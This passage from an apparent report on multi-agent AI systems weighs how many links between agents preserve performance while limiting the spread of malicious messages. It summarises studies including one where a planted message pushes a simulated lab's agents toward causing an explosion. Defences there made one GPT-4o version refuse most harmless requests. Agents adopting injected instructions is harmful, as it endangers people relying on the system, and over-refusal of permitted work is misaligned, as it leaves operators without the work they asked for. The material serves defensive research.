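Sparse graphs can also slow a group down. In the naming game, QwQ populations took up to 12.2 times as long to agree with four links per agent as when fully connected, but at most 1.8 times as long with 16 links and 1.05 times as long with 256. Passaro and colleagues counted a population as agreed once more than 98% of recent meetings succeeded. Among 10,000 agents, limiting each to 16 links removed more than 99.8% of the links in the complete graph but less than doubled the time to agree.

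The populations based on GPT-4o and Phi-4 followed the same pattern, but those based on Llama did not. For three pairs of words, the Llama populations agreed fastest on the sparsest graph. For the pair "young" and "old", they never agreed on a word when fully connected, but always did with four links per agent. When the researchers reshuffled the agents' partners before every meeting, the four-link populations also failed to agree. Fixed neighbours apparently let small groups settle on a word, which could then spread.

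In most other cases, fixed neighbours delayed agreement. On the uneven graph, reshuffling partners shortened the time to agreement by 14% in the median case and by 45% in the ten slowest. Local groups that have settled on different words take time to reconcile, and an operator who fixes partners to contain infections has to accept some delay.

Cutting links occasionally changed which word won. With GPT-4o, "tall" won at least 99.5% of runs in fully connected populations, while "short" won at least 94.5% on the four-link graph. The winner changed in only two of 42 combinations of model and word pair, and neither word is more correct than the other. Still, operators have reason to check what a team decides after links are cut, as well as how quickly it decides.

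### Work that divides and work that does not

The number of links a job needs depends heavily on whether agents can do its parts separately. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams in 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement. In one arrangement, agents worked without exchanging messages and a final step joined their outputs. In another, a coordinator directed the other agents. In a third, all the agents debated with one another. The next table gives each team's score relative to a single agent's.

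| Task | Single agent's score | No links between agents | Coordinator | All linked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% | +81% | +75% |
| Web research | 32% | −35% | 0% | +9% |
| Office tasks | 63% | −11% | −1% | +6% |
| Software repair | 52% | −15% | −3% | −5% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | −70% | −50% | −42% |

Financial analysis is easy to split into independent parts. One agent can read the news, a second can read company filings and a third can study operations, and none of them needs the others until the end. Agents without any links achieved about 70% of the best team's gain. An operator could therefore cut every link between these agents and still do much better than with a single agent.

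Planning in Minecraft, a building game, is different because every step depends on the last. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted the item. A team split this into three jobs, two of which were unnecessary. The team did very badly when all the links between its agents were cut, and even with every link in place it did far worse than a single agent. For such tasks, giving one agent the whole sequence is better than looking for the right number of links. It is also the safest choice, since an agent that works alone has no teammates to infect.

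The scores without links may be low partly because the final step only joined the agents' outputs, without comparing them or taking a vote. A better final step might recover some of the losses without adding a link between agents. All arrangements also had the same total allowance of text, so messages left less room for reasoning. An operator willing to pay for more text might lose less to coordination.

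In the paper's best-known figures, teams without links amplify errors 17.2 times and teams with a coordinator 4.4 times. These figures estimate the extra computation caused by coordination failures, based on the text that agents produce, and do not count wrong results. The paper reports that failed tasks increased by a factor of 1.1 to 1.3. Its average success rates imply that agents without links failed 1.18 times as often as a single agent, and teams with a coordinator 1.01 times as often. The 17.2 and 4.4 figures also did not significantly predict performance in an analysis that accounted for other factors. They are not evidence that errors spread more easily between isolated agents, which exchanged no messages.

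Kim and colleagues' firmest result is that teams help less when a single agent is good at the task. When a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time, adding agents tended to lower performance. The newest models in the study were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all from 2025. If the same limit applies to stronger models, fewer tasks will justify using a team.

Extra links can also add work without improving results. Letting workers talk to one another as well as to the coordinator raised the average number of turns per task from 28 to 44, while the success rate went from 46.3% to 45.2%, a difference too small to be meaningful. Those links between workers would be the first to cut. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), text use per agent in software development was lowest in teams of about eight and rose in larger teams. That suggests clusters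 of about eight agents, although the result covers only text use and not the quality of the software.

### Measuring safety and work together

Most of these studies measured either how far harm spreads or how well a team works. Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) measured both in *Multi-Agent Security Tax*. They simulated a chemistry laboratory run by seven agents and sent one of them a message designed to cause an explosion. They ran each combination of model and defence 36 times and defined robustness as the share of runs that ended without an explosion. To measure cooperation, they gave individual agents unusual but harmless instructions and counted how many the agents followed.

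They used safety instructions and "vaccines" as defences and did not cut any links. The vaccines are false memories of having handled a malicious message safely. In the passive versions of these defences, agents only refuse, while in the active versions they also warn others. The table gives averages over five OpenAI models from 2024.

| Defence | Runs without an explosion | Harmless instructions followed |
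|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 87% |
| Passive instructions | 87% | 52% |
| Active instructions | 88% | 61% |
| Passive vaccines | 83% | 88% |
| Active vaccines | 90% | 88% |

One version of GPT-4o prevented every explosion when it had active instructions, but the share of harmless requests it followed fell from 92% to 17%. The instructions would have looked successful in a test that measured only robustness. Vaccines barely reduced compliance with harmless requests on average, but they did not help every model. GPT-4o mini caused an explosion in half of its runs both with and without the passive vaccine.

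These results affect how many links an operator can keep, because a defence that lowers q raises the maximum. An operator who can reduce adoption without making agents suspicious of ordinary requests may not have to cut any links. Warnings in agents' instructions stopped nearly all spread in the coding-team experiment described earlier, but they need the same test for lost cooperation.

Studying cut links would require a different measure of cooperation, because an agent with a single link may follow every request it receives while the team fails because an important report never reaches that agent. Peigné and colleagues suggest measuring the outcomes of the whole system. A fair comparison would run the same jobs on each graph, once without an attack and once with a planted infection, and record the share of jobs completed and agents infected.

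### Choosing the number of links

An operator can replace the theorem's assumptions with measurements from its own system:

1. Run the job with a single agent. If a team does no better, use the single agent.
2. List the handoffs that the job depends on, and protect those links before removing any others. Include a second route for the evidence that the final decision needs.
3. Run the remaining work without an attack at several numbers of links, such as 0, 2, 4 and 8. The smallest number that meets the target is k_min. The measured curve already includes the effect of shared mistakes.
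4. Plant a harmless test claim in one agent, count how many exposures each link carries before the agent is reset, and count how often recipients adopt the claim. This gives τ and q. Repeat the test at different numbers of links, since adoption per link may fall when agents read more sources.
5. Calculate 1/(q × τ), using the upper end of the plausible range for q, and stay well below the result.
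6. Choose the smallest number of links that meets the target, check the spectral radius of the effective graph, and run the whole system with and without a planted infection.

Suppose 20 of 100 exposed agents adopt the test claim and each link carries 0.3 exposures. The true adoption rate could plausibly be as high as 29%, in which case the reproduction number would reach one at 1/(0.29 × 0.3), or 11.5 links. To keep it below one half, the operator can allow at most five links. Suppose also that the team completes 81% of jobs with two links, 88% with four and 89% with eight. If the target is 88%, the operator should choose four links, which gives an estimated reproduction number of at most 0.35.

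A more contagious text can remove that margin. If agents adopt it 80% of the time, the maximum falls to 4.2 links, and four links give a reproduction number of 0.96. Cutting to two links would lower this to 0.48, but the team would miss the target. If infected agents send at a steady rate, resetting them in half the time would also lower it to 0.48, and the team could keep all four links.
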